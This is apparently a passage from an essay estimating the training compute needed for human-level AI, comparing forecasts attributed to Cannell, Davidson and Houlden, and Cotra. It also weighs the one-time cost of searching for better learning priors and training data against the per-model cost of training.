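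| Cannell | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | 2 to 4 |
| *LessWrong* post | Probably more than today's 10^26 FLOP | Less than 2 |

(The last row applies the post's view that most remedies would take more computation than leading systems use now.)

The disagreement is greater beyond human level, where Davidson and Houlden add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude and Cannell expects no sudden gains of that size. Comparisons with the brain can't settle this, because the brain's existence only sets a lower bound on how far software can improve.

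### Finding a good prior once and training many times

All these estimates count the operations in a training run. They leave out the search for the design and priors that make the run cheap. Developers pay for that search once and can then use the result in every model:

cost per model = search cost ÷ number of models + training cost

Suppose a search takes 10^30 FLOP and finds a prior that cuts training from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP. After about 100 training runs, the prior would have saved as much compute as the search used. But a company with 10^21 FLOP/s can perform about 3 × 10^28 operations in a year, so the search would occupy all its computers for more than 30 years. Training could therefore take 100 times less compute, but the company couldn't achieve that improvement through this search.

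Cotra's median estimate was that, with 2020 training methods, it would take about 10^33 FLOP to find a learner that could be described in about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. At 3 × 10^28 FLOP a year, the same company would need about 30,000 years. If that were the only way to find priors as good as a person's, the brain's 10^24 operations would be a poor guide to what AI developers could achieve on existing hardware.

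Researchers usually search less blindly, because they can test ideas on small models, study the brain for clues and work out why a method fails. Some inherited drives, such as curiosity, are easy to program. Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether the rest of what people inherit is as easy to program, and this is one of their main disagreements.

Better training data can also be a one-time expense, because a company that pays experts or runs AI models to produce it can use it to train many later models. But if each new generation of AI needs harder training data than the last, as Forethought expects once AI has passed the best human experts, the company will have to pay for new data each time.
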